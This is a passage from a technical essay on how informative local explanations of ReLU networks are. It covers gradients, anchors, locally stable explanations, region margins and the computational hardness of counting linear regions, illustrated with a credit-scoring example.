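They expect similar results for gradients smoothed over small neighborhoods. SHAP draws on much more of the function, since it scores features by averaging the output over many altered inputs, but it is still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

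### A known grid and an unknown one

The grid result is the closest to ReLU networks. The customer knows how the input space divides into cells and that the function is linear in each, but doesn't know the formula for any cell. The output and gradient at x₀ together determine the formula for the whole cell containing x₀. If the random inputs all land in that cell, the problem reduces to the linear case, which proves the result.

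The customer learns more when the cell contains more of the data. Dividing each of 35 features into 10 intervals gives 10³⁵ cells. If inputs were spread evenly across them, a random input would land in the cell of x₀ with probability 10⁻³⁵. The gradient still counts as informative, even though the drop in complexity for one random input is proportional to that probability.

Günther and colleagues allow the function to jump between cells, so the formula for one cell implies nothing about the next. But a ReLU network's output is continuous, so crossing a boundary can change its gradient only in the direction perpendicular to that boundary. In the credit example, a customer who knows the left formula and the boundary can infer that the slope for x₂ is also 1 on the right, but the slope for x₁ there could be anything.

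With a trained network, however, the customer doesn't know the boundaries either, because they depend on the trained weights. The splice then has a simple piecewise linear version. For a function of one feature, take

2·ReLU(x − x₀ + ε) − 4·ReLU(x − x₀ + ε/2) + 4·ReLU(x − x₀ − ε/2) − 2·ReLU(x − x₀ − ε).

This sum is zero at x₀ and at every point more than ε away from it. Its absolute value never exceeds ε, and its slope at x₀ is −2. Adding it to a network whose slope at x₀ is 1 therefore changes the gradient explanation from +1 to −1. With ε = 0.001, the four extra neurons change the output by at most 0.001, and only within 0.001 of x₀. For more features, one can use a 2018 theorem by Arora and colleagues that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. Günther and colleagues don't state this case, but their argument implies that a gradient is uninformative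 if the customer knows only that the model is a ReLU network of unknown size.

A limit on the network's size would change this, because neurons used for a hidden reversal can't be used to fit other inputs. Günther and colleagues use a similar argument for decision trees of limited depth, but they don't analyze fixed-size ReLU networks.

The framework also doesn't account for probabilities. A reversal confined to a tiny interval around x₀ would be surprising in an ordinary trained network. In Zhang and Wu's digit classifiers, the gradients around an image were usually similar to the gradient at the image itself. Someone who knows this can reasonably expect a reported slope to hold approximately nearby, even though the slope doesn't guarantee it. The negative theorems are about guarantees, which matter most when whoever provides the explanation might have chosen an unusual network.

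### Reporting the region with the formula

One can also add information to the explanation instead of restricting the class of functions. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius r and a rate δ, such that explanations within distance r of x₀ change by at most δ per unit of distance. They prove that adding r and δ makes gradients informative for differentiable functions with bounded gradients, for which the gradient alone is uninformative.

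For a ReLU network, r can be the region margin, because the gradient is constant inside a ball of that radius and any δ works. If the ball crosses a boundary where the gradient jumps, no δ works, because two points on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount.

Reporting the whole region gives more information than reporting the margin. Every function consistent with the report must equal w·x + b throughout the region, so it can't fit random labels there. In the credit example, the applicant at (0.49, 1) learns from the gradient only that using more credit raises the score. If the bank reports that the score is x₁ + x₂ as long as x₁ is at most 0.5, the applicant can also see that the formula covers an increase in x₁ of only 0.01, but not that the score falls beyond that point. To show that, the bank would have to add the gradient jump, (−2, 0),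 which it can compute with the one-neuron formula.

Such a report can be long. With 35 features, regions can average up to 70 faces, and each face needs an inequality with 36 numbers. A shorter version would use at most 70 numbers to state how far each feature can rise or fall before the formula changes, with the others held fixed. Because the region is convex, these limits also cover some combined changes, such as half the permitted change in each of two features.

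The guarantee has to hold without exception. An anchor explanation gives a rule that defines a box around x₀ and the share of inputs in the box that receive the same label as x₀. Günther and colleagues prove that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if that share is 100 percent but not if it is lower. Even at 99 percent, a deep tree can have its exceptions in tiny leaves around whichever inputs are tested. By the same reasoning, a formula that is right for most of a box guarantees less than it appears to.

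### Why not list every region?

Unlike the customer, an auditor who has the network's weights has enough information to determine the whole function. For the auditor, the class F therefore contains only f, and by definition no explanation can be informative. But the auditor may still not know how the function behaves, because working that out takes computation. Listing every region with its formula would seem to provide that knowledge.

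Even counting the regions is intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under any of the six definitions of a region. A fast method would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The boundaries in a network with one hidden layer are flat, and counting the cells formed by flat boundaries was already known to be #P-hard.

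With two hidden layers, it is already hard to tell whether the function has more than one linear piece. The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with one input per variable. It outputs zero everywhere except in small cubes around the points that represent satisfying assignments. If there are none, the network is zero everywhere. An auditor may therefore have the exact local formula, zero, and still face an NP-complete problem in finding out whether the network ever computes anything else. (With one hidden layer, a fast test exists.)

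Even a rough estimate of the number of linear pieces is hard to compute. With three hidden layers and n inputs, a similar construction produces either one linear piece or at least 2ⁿ + 1 (more than 34 billion for 35 inputs), and telling these cases apart is NP-hard. Checking a proposed simplification is also hard, because deciding whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any of these problems in general.

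Stargalla and colleagues also concluded that region counting with n inputs cannot be done in 2^(o(n)) time, meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. That result relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, cannot be solved that fast. Two papers refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the result has lost its support. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) for 3-SAT, which is still far more than polynomial, so the NP-hardness results stand.

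The refutation doesn't make region counting practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider a slightly weaker lower bound still plausible, namely that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any ε above zero. If that bound holds, the reduction of Stargalla and colleagues also rules out counting regions that fast.

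These are worst-case results, and Stargalla and colleagues note that the regions of trained networks may be easier to count. But counting them quickly wouldn't make the list of regions short enough to read. Even the small networks of Gaines and Bi had about five million regions. OpenBox and Aletheia avoid this problem by listing only the regions that contain data, so they don't examine the function's behavior elsewhere.

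### When sensitivity at one input is enough

Many users want to know how the output responds to small changes at one input rather than reconstruct the function, and the local formula gives exactly that. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that explanation algorithms examine the function around x₀, so their results inevitably restrict how it can behave there, and that one can't judge an algorithm from each explanation in isolation.

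That is a good reason to study algorithms over many inputs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A gradient rules out every function with a different slope at x₀. The framework treats the gradient as uninformative in a rich class because random inputs almost never land close enough to x₀ for the slope to matter. A user who cares only about inputs that close to x₀ can still rely on the gradient.

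The gradient doesn't show how small the changes must be for the formula to hold. Suppose two credit applicants, at (0.3, 1) and (0.49, 1), both receive the gradient (1, 1) and plan to use 0.15 more of their available credit. The formula predicts that each score will rise by 0.15. The first applicant has a margin of 0.2, and the prediction is correct. The second has a margin of only 0.01, and the score falls from 1.49 to 1.36. Reporting the margins would show which applicant can rely on the formula. In the ordinary digit network of Lee and colleagues, most margins were smaller than the smallest change an image file could record.

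The formula is most useful when the applicant has no specific plan for the bank to score, because it gives the score for every combination of changes that stays within the region.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses, such as those covered by the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. A ReLU network's explanation is locally stable at almost every input, because the margin is positive everywhere except on a boundary. A developer could therefore truthfully assert local stability even with a radius of 0.0006. The requirement would be meaningful only if a regulator set a minimum radius based on the changes people can actually make.
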